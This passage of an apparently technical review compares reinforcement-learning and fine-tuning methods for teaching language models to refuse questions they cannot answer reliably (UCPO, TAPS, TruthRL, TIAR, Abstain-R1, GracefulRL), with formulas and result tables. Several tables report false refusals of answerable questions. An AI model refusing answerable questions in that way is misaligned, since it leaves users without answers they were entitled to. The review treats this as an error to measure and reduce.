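*UCPO* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the incentive to refuse for each group of replies. It starts from rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed value in between for a refusal, and identifies two failures. When the model does well, refusals get a negative advantage and disappear, but when it does badly, refusals dominate the updates and the model stops attempting answers.

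Their condition for the first failure is the break-even rule. With these rewards, the break-even point equals the refusal reward, and a refusal's advantage becomes negative exactly when the group's accuracy exceeds that reward. This is the intended behaviour for the question being scored, and it does harm only if the model also stops refusing other questions that it gets wrong.

UCPO calculates the advantages of correct and wrong answers from those answers alone. A refusal's advantage is that of a correct answer multiplied by

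γ = [W / (U + W)] × (1 − U) − [C / (C + W)] × U,

where *C*, *W* and *U* are the shares of correct, wrong and refused replies in the group. In the earlier group of two correct answers, two refusals and four wrong answers,

γ = (0.5/0.75) × 0.75 − (0.25/0.75) × 0.25 ≈ 0.42.

A correct answer has an advantage of 1.41, so a refusal gets 0.59, about twice its advantage under GRPO. In the group with four correct answers, a refusal gets 0.15 instead of −0.30. UCPO therefore encourages some refusals even when two-thirds of the attempted answers are right.

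The formula has no fixed break-even point. It reaches zero at 22% refusals if 90% of the attempted answers are correct, at 44% if half are, and at 72% if 10% are. UCPO also smooths and stretches γ for small groups, which changes the exact values. The formula prevents the model from collapsing into always refusing or never refusing, but it can also lead the model to refuse a question it usually gets right.

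The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on maths problems (MATH500) and on multiple-choice questions (MMLU-Redux2). The rates are calculated from the published precision and F1 scores.

| Refusal reward | MATH500: correct | Wrong | Refused | THS | MMLU-Redux2: correct | Wrong | Refused | THS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.8 | 54.2 | 0 | 0 | 65.2 | 34.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 28.5 | 41.0 | 30.5 | −6 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 0 | 21 |
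| Fixed at 0.5 | 16.4 | 12.1 | 71.5 | 6 | 65.4 | 17.5 | 17.1 | 33 |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 7.1 | 5.5 | 87.4 | 3 | 63.8 | 19.1 | 17.1 | 28 |
| UCPO | 45.3 | 29.0 | 25.7 | 21 | 60.1 | 14.0 | 26.0 | 34 |

UCPO made a large difference on MATH500, where the fixed rewards of 0.5 and 0.8 led the model to refuse most problems. On MMLU-Redux2, it performed about as well as a fixed reward of 0.5. Its main benefit for this model is that developers don't have to search for a suitable reward for each dataset.

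Zeng and colleagues also checked which questions UCPO made Qwen3-8B refuse. A version of the model trained only for accuracy answered 55.1% of the refused MMLU-Redux2 questions correctly, compared with 87.6% of the whole test set. The refused questions were much harder than average, but a model trained from the same starting point could still answer more than half of them.

### Training for accuracy and refusing afterwards

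To prevent collapse, Che and colleagues take refusal out of training. Their model always answers, and each answer comes with a confidence score. Training rewards both correct answers and accurate confidence. After training, the developer sets a confidence threshold and withholds answers that score below it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, propose an even simpler recipe called TAPS. It trains the model with ordinary GRPO, using a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else. At test time, the model answers every question, and a separate method estimates how likely each answer is to be right. The system replaces low-confidence answers with a refusal.

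The two main confidence estimates, of four tested, are semantic entropy over ten extra samples and a probe that reads the model's hidden state at the end of its reply. Fitting the probe requires answers marked right or wrong, but running it afterwards takes little computation. Changing the confidence threshold changes how often the system refuses, without retraining.

The comparison covers Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, which has questions about both famous and obscure subjects. For each competing method, Zhang, Wang and colleagues set the threshold so that TAPS answered the same share of questions as that method, then compared the percentage of answers that were wrong. The table shows averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

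| Rival | Questions answered | Wrong: rival | Wrong: starting model with probe | Wrong: TAPS with semantic entropy | Wrong: TAPS with probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 42.7 | 29.0 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 20.9 |
| TruthRL, r = 0 | 55.8 | 26.9 | 31.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| UCPO | 41.4 | 32.0 | 26.1 | 25.5 | 22.6 |

TAPS with the probe outperformed the three other methods on average, but its lead over TruthRL is small and comes from one model. Across three refusal rewards, its error rate was 5.1 points lower than TruthRL's on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before answering, and 0.3 points higher on the other two models. TAPS therefore appears to match TruthRL, and it adds an adjustable refusal rate.

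R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a probe on the starting model, which had no further training. On PopQA, 71.6% of the answers from Qwen3-8B trained with UCPO were wrong. UCPO's weakness may come from a filter that drops any group of answers to a question unless it includes both correct and wrong ones. If the model gets every attempt at an obscure PopQA question wrong, UCPO gives it no training to refuse that question.

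To find out where TruthRL's gains come from, Zhang, Wang and colleagues split the error rate among answered questions into parts:

error rate = e/c − G_ans − [(1 − c)/c] × G_dis.

Here *e* is the starting model's error rate on all questions, and *c* is the share of questions the model answers after training. G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis is the share of refused questions that the starting model got wrong.

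For Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, TruthRL answered 72.7% of the questions and got 16.2% of those wrong. The starting model with semantic entropy got 22.1% wrong at the same refusal rate. The two methods chose which questions to refuse almost equally well, with a G_dis of 86.2% for TruthRL and 86.8% for semantic entropy. TruthRL's G_ans was 6.1 points, which accounts for the whole difference in error rate. The averages over all nine combinations show the same pattern, with a G_dis of 84.3% for TruthRL and 84.6% for semantic entropy. On these datasets, TruthRL's advantage over a good confidence threshold came from learning to answer better.

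TruthRL was also hard to adjust. Raising the refusal reward from −0.5 to 0 and then to 0.5 should move the break-even point from 25% to 75%, but the share of questions answered changed by less than 5 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-7B, the model answered almost everything with a refusal reward of −1 and far less with −0.9, and higher rewards made little further difference. GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards probably explains much of this, because on a question the model always gets wrong when it answers, a refusal gets the same advantage with a reward of −0.9 as with 0.

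Accuracy training has a drawback for TAPS too. It raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often made Llama's own confidence signals, including semantic entropy, less reliable. The probe stayed more reliable because Zhang, Wang and colleagues refitted it after training.

TAPS trained and tested each model on the same dataset and fitted its probe there too, so it reports no results on other datasets. TruthRL did reduce wrong answers on datasets outside its training. A probe's advantage may shrink on unfamiliar subjects, as it did in Newman and colleagues' study of long answers. A direct test would train both TruthRL and TAPS on CRAG, fit the probe there, and compare them on Natural Questions at the same refusal rate.

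## Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared on held-out questions

TruthRL reduced wrong answers on three datasets outside its training, but that doesn't show whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same questions would have done as well. The 2024 comparisons don't settle this either, because the methods performed about equally on Natural Questions in the Idk experiments, and RLKF was tested on a dataset that was also used in its training. Three studies from 2026 used both SFT and reinforcement learning and tested the models on other datasets, but most of their test questions were ones no model could answer, unlike the questions R-Tuning was designed for.

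### Questions that no one can answer

The questions that R-Tuning labels unknown have answers, which another model may know. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) studies questions that have no answer, such as a maths problem that asks for x² + y but never defines y. The correct label for that problem is the same for every model, because the wording shows that it can't be answered. A model can learn to notice missing information without learning anything about the limits of its own knowledge.

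Models can often recognize unanswerable questions before any refusal training. *AbstentionOPSD* reports that Qwen3-4B refused 47.0% of the unanswerable questions in a test of 744. Adding two sentences to the prompt, which told the model to answer if it could and abstain otherwise, raised this to 74.8%. The method then trained the model to respond the same way without those sentences, using ten updates on one problem about a payphone call that omitted the initial price. After training, the model refused 86.1% of the unanswerable questions. On the part of the test drawn from other datasets, which included history and graduate-level science, the share of questions handled correctly rose from 63.0% to 83.3%. Good results on held-out questions may therefore mean that training made the model more likely to act on what it could already recognize.

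### From questions about time to other subjects

In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on TimeQA, a dataset in which each question concerns a particular period and comes with a long article. One question asks who Anna Karina's spouse was from 1966 to 1967. GPT-4o answered "Pierre Fabre", but she was married to him from 1968 to 1974, so the target answer is "No Answer". The dataset has an easy version with explicit dates and a hard one with vaguer expressions, such as "early 1980s".

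Supervised fine-tuning used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, trained on all the questions. Reinforcement learning used models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but the held-out tests include only the 1.5B model. That model was first trained to copy reasoning written by OpenAI's o1 on 1,000 to 2,100 of the questions, then trained with GRPO.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues tested the models on three other datasets. SQuAD 2.0 has questions about passages, and about half of the test questions have no answer in the passage. MMLU and HellaSwag are multiple-choice, and in HellaSwag the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a text. The researchers removed the right option from 12% of the items in each of these two. The rates below are calculated from their counts, and "false" means refusals of answerable questions.

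| Model and training | HellaSwag: unanswerable refused | False | MMLU: unanswerable refused | False | SQuAD: unanswerable refused | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 15.0 | 15.2 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 82.7 | 71.3 |
| 1.5B, SFT on easy | 17.9 | 9.1 | 11.7 | 7.6 | 68.7 | 45.3 |
| 1.5B, SFT on hard | 8.3 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 6.8 | 58.1 | 39.3 |
| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on easy | 2.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
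| 1.5B, reinforcement learning on hard | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – |
| 7B, none | 2.9 | 2.5 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 12.6 | 1.3 |
| 7B, SFT on easy | 13.8 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 5.2 | 69.4 | 22.5 |
| 7B, SFT on hard | 3.3 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 1.8 | 67.3 | 24.4 |

Reinforcement learning almost eliminated refusals on held-out questions. The 1.5B model refused 2,313 of the 3,000 SQuAD questions before training on the easy TimeQA questions and 15 afterward. On the easy TimeQA test, the trained model refused about 38% of the unanswerable questions and 9% of the answerable ones, so it had learned some selective refusal that it didn't apply elsewhere.

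Zhou, Jin and colleagues conclude that the ability to refuse is hard to transfer to other domains. That is a fair reading of the multiple-choice results but too pessimistic about SFT on SQuAD. After SFT on the easy questions, the 7B model refused 1,180 more SQuAD questions, and 74% of the extra refusals were right, compared with about 48% expected from random refusals. SQuAD is also the test most like TimeQA, since both require the model to check a passage.

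The multiple-choice tests mix the two kinds of unanswerable question. A model needs some knowledge of the right answer to detect that it is missing from the options. When the right answer is present but the model lacks the knowledge to pick it, the tests score a refusal as an error, although it would count as a success under R-Tuning.

The 1.5B comparison uses the same starting model and question source, but it changes more than the training method. Only the reinforcement learning model learned to write out its reasoning, and Zhou, Jin and colleagues give no held-out results for a model trained with only the reasoning stage. The reward also favoured guessing. A correct answer earned up to 2, a correct refusal earned 1, and a wrong answer earned as little as 0, the same as a false refusal. Ignoring partial credit, a model that gets half of the answerable questions right should refuse only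 when a question is more than 50% likely to have no answer. TruthRL's penalty for wrong answers would have made guessing less attractive.

### The share of unanswerable questions

Only 12.4% of the easy TimeQA training questions had no answer. When Zhou, Jin and colleagues raised this share to 50%, the model refused every test question. Its accuracy was 11.24%, the share of test questions for which refusing was right.

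*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) reports similar instability in models that search for information. SFT with added refusals produced refusal rates of only 10% to 13%. Reinforcement learning with added unanswerable questions produced a refusal rate of 52.2% when it started from the original model, but a model that began with SFT ignored those questions. In a separate run from the original model, a refusal reward of 0.05 was enough to produce a refusal rate of 99.9%. Comparing SFT with reinforcement learning at only one data mix or refusal reward can therefore favour either method.

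### How TIAR changes the training signal

*TIAR* uses TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1 but gives refusals a second push that depends on the model's other attempts at the same question. Let *p* be the share of attempted answers that are correct, leaving out refusals. After GRPO has calculated the advantages, TIAR changes those of the refusals:

new advantage = GRPO advantage + λ × (1 − 2p).

The constant λ is 1 in the main experiments. In a group with two correct answers, two refusals and four wrong answers, *p* is 1/3, so a refusal's advantage rises from 0.30 to 0.63. In a group with four correct answers, two refusals and two wrong answers, the advantage falls from −0.30 to −0.63.

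TIAR's adjustment always has the same sign as TruthRL's original advantage, so it strengthens TruthRL's updates without moving the break-even point from 50%. If all eight replies are refusals, *p* is undefined and TIAR changes nothing, so it can't make a model that has stopped answering start again.

Putting the same adjustment into the reward would shift the group's mean and weaken the signal for correct answers on hard questions. In a test, that version's accuracy was 0.76 points lower than TruthRL's and its refusal score only 0.15 points higher.

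### R-Tuning and TIAR by question type

The TIAR experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B on 656 CRAG questions, all of which have known answers, so the refusals in training were for questions that the model couldn't answer. The R-Tuning baseline labelled a question unknown only if all 256 sampled answers were wrong. The other baselines were SFT on the model's own correct answers, DPO with refusals ranked above wrong answers, and TruthRL.

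The tests come from AbstentionBench, a collection of 20 datasets with questions a model should decline. Recall is the share of these questions that the model refused, precision is the share of its refusals that were correct, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. A model that refuses everything has an F1 of 67 if half of the questions are unanswerable. The table shows Llama's results on one dataset per question type.

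| Question type | R-Tuning: recall | Precision | F1 | SFT on correct answers: F1 | DPO: F1 | TruthRL: F1 | TIAR: recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | 95.7 | 88.0 | 91.7 | 97.9 | 93.9 | 95.8 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 97.9 |
| Unclear intent | 90.6 | 75.5 | 82.4 | 85.9 | 84.4 | 84.5 | 92.4 | 77.9 | 84.6 |
| Facts that change over time | 66.1 | 74.1 | 69.9 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 75.1 | 73.9 | 74.5 |
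| Maths with missing information | 60.7 | 99.1 | 75.3 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 78.9 | 63.8 | 99.1 | 77.6 |
| False premises | 45.6 | 72.6 | 56.0 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 58.0 | 46.7 | 77.3 | 58.2 |
| Controversial questions | 67.7 | 84.1 | 75.0 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 74.8 | 69.7 | 83.9 | 76.2 |

R-Tuning's F1 ranges from 91.7 on known unknowns to 56.0 on false premises, where it missed more than half of the questions it should have refused. R-Tuning alone doesn't explain that low score, since the other four methods scored between 57.1 and 58.2. The starting model made a much larger difference:

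| Question type (Qwen3-8B, F1) | R-Tuning | SFT on correct answers | DPO | TruthRL | TIAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known unknowns | 82.1 | 89.8 | 83.6 | 85.2 | 79.3 |
| Unclear intent | 91.2 | 90.4 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| Facts that change over time | 81.2 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 80.4 |
| Maths with missing information | 92.4 | 91.9 | 92.5 | 92.9 | 94.0 |
| False premises | 79.9 | 70.3 | 78.0 | 79.1 | 79.7 |
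| Controversial questions | 87.0 | 72.4 | 87.1 | 86.7 | 87.2 |

With Llama, TIAR averaged 78.2 over the six types, compared with 75.1 for R-Tuning. With Qwen, R-Tuning did about the same or slightly better, averaging 85.6 to TIAR's 85.3. These results don't show that reinforcement learning is generally better than R-Tuning's SFT.

The questions about changing facts are the closest to the training data, because CRAG also consists of factual questions and both can require knowledge the model lacks. On these questions, Llama trained with TIAR refused 75.1% of those it should have refused, compared with 66.1% when trained with R-Tuning, at about the same precision. The questions with false premises are also factual, but the reason for refusing them is different. The maths, controversial and unclear questions differ from CRAG in both subject and reason for refusing.

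Many of the differences in scores are too small to interpret. The rates for known unknowns are consistent with a test of 23 unanswerable questions, so TIAR's 6-point lead with Llama comes from three questions. Each method had a single training run, and the judge model's ratings matched human ratings only 82.3% of the time in an earlier check. TIAR beat TruthRL on only 17 of the 31 AbstentionBench subsets. Setting λ to 0.3 gave worse results than either 0 or 0.5, which may be due to variation between runs.

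The comparison keeps the starting model and the 656 questions the same, but the labels and the proportion of refusals in the training data differ. More importantly, the results table has no scores for the models before training. Llama and Qwen may already have refused many of these questions, so it is unclear how much any of the five methods improved them.

SFT on the model's own correct answers matched TruthRL's average with Llama (77.8) but trailed it by 5 points with Qwen. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compares this kind of SFT with GRPO more carefully, though only for accuracy. When both methods used the same mixed set of prompts, GRPO was 9.2 points more accurate than SFT on a familiar test but only 3.5 points more accurate on a held-out one. An iterated version of SFT, run on a different set of prompts, trailed GRPO by 7.7 points on the familiar test and 2.7 points on the held-out one,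 though the 2.7-point gap could have been due to chance.

### Reasoning examples followed by GRPO

*Abstain-R1* tests each stage of training separately. Liang, Zhai and Kang first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples from AbstentionBench datasets, about half of them unanswerable. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reasoning and the target replies, which refuse unanswerable questions and state what is missing. The second stage used GRPO on maths problems, about 30% of them unanswerable.

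The reward for refusing an unanswerable problem was 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judged that the explanation matched a reference. For an answerable problem, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong answer and −1 for a refusal. Responses in the right format received an additional point.

This reward works against the kind of refusal R-Tuning teaches. If a problem is complete but too hard for the model, guessing earns at least 0 and refusing earns −1, so the reward favors guessing. The penalty does limit false refusals, which rose from 20.4% to 36.2% without it, but refusals of unanswerable questions also rose, from 68.1% to 82.4%.

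| Training | Answerable: correct | Answerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused | Unanswerable: refused with correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 18.8 | 9.4 | 0.6 |
| Five examples in the prompt | 50.4 | 23.2 | 59.2 | 44.4 |
| SFT only | 55.4 | 17.3 | 51.9 | 37.0 |
| GRPO only | 53.3 | 12.5 | 65.1 | 8.5 |
| Both, without unanswerable questions | 67.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Both, without the explanation reward | 55.9 | 17.2 | 64.5 | 50.2 |
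| SFT on both stages' questions | 47.1 | 24.1 | 78.4 | 63.6 |
| Both stages (Abstain-R1) | 57.2 | 20.4 | 68.1 | 55.1 |

GRPO alone taught the model to refuse almost as many unanswerable questions as the full method did, with fewer false refusals. SFT mostly contributed the explanations.

The last two rows give the fairest comparison of the two methods, because both models trained on questions from both stages and the second round lasted the same number of steps. The SFT model refused more of the unanswerable questions, but its accuracy on the answerable ones was 10 points lower. Liang, Zhai and Kang prefer GRPO for this reason. However, the SFT model also copied DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on the second set of questions, and they don't report whether it trained on the same share of unanswerable questions.

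This test draws on the same datasets as the SFT examples, so it doesn't measure transfer. The breakdown by subject still suggests that the second stage, which covered only maths, helped most with that subject. In maths, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 6.4% to 68.6%, while false refusals fell from 4.5% to 0.4%. For world knowledge, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 20.5% to 58.5%, but false refusals also rose, from 21.5% to 39.0%, and correct answers fell from 42.5% to 37.0%.

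For held-out tests, Liang, Zhai and Kang used SelfAware, which includes questions with no agreed answer, and three sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Held-out test | Unanswerable refused, before → after | Answerable refused, before → after | Answerable correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carnatic music | 39.7 → 45.5 | 35.4 → 38.9 | 20.1 → 20.4 |
| MMLU | 15.0 → 14.6 | 4.6 → 2.6 | 56.7 → 57.7 |
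| PopQA | 35.8 → 60.6 | 8.6 → 12.0 | 77.6 → 77.4 |
| SelfAware | 82.3 → 91.4 | – | – |

Only PopQA shows a large and selective gain. Refusals hardly changed on MMLU, and on the questions about Carnatic music, a South Indian tradition, the model still refused answerable questions nearly as often as unanswerable ones. The SelfAware result is hard to interpret because the evaluation left out the dataset's 2,337 answerable questions.

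All four rows compare the full method with the untrained model. Without held-out results for SFT alone and GRPO alone, it is unclear how much each stage contributed to the gain on PopQA.

### Learning from the model's own limits

Abstain-R1 learned from questions that no one can answer. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, instead trained Qwen3-4B-Base on maths problems with checkable answers, so it learned to refuse the ones it was likely to get wrong. They then tested it on AbstentionBench, where many questions have no answer.

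Their method, GracefulRL, maximises

(1 − c) × ln P(correct) + c × ln(1 − P(wrong)),

where *c* sets how cautious the model should be. If the model refuses almost every time, P(correct) is close to 0, where its logarithm is very steep. Training therefore still pushes the model towards answering, which ordinary policy gradients largely fail to do at that point. On problems from the AIME maths competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and correct answers by only 3.1 points.

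During training, each problem came with an instruction that matched the value of *c*, such as "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." The same model could then be more or less cautious on request. On AbstentionBench, its average F1 rose from 0.472 at *c* = 0.2 to 0.677 at *c* = 0.8. The general-purpose Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 scored 0.590.

This suggests that refusal learned from hard maths problems can carry over to questions without answers. The evidence is limited because the two models had different training and the cautious instruction may have raised the score by itself. *AbstentionOPSD* found a large effect from a short prompt on another Qwen3-4B model. Arora and colleagues also didn't train a comparison model with SFT.

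Becker and colleagues provide some evidence for SFT. The model they trained on rewritten replies refused a much larger share of unanswerable questions in all three parts of UnknownBench, which include questions with false premises and invented concepts. It also refused about half of the requests for biographies, so some of this increase probably reflects a general tendency to refuse more often.
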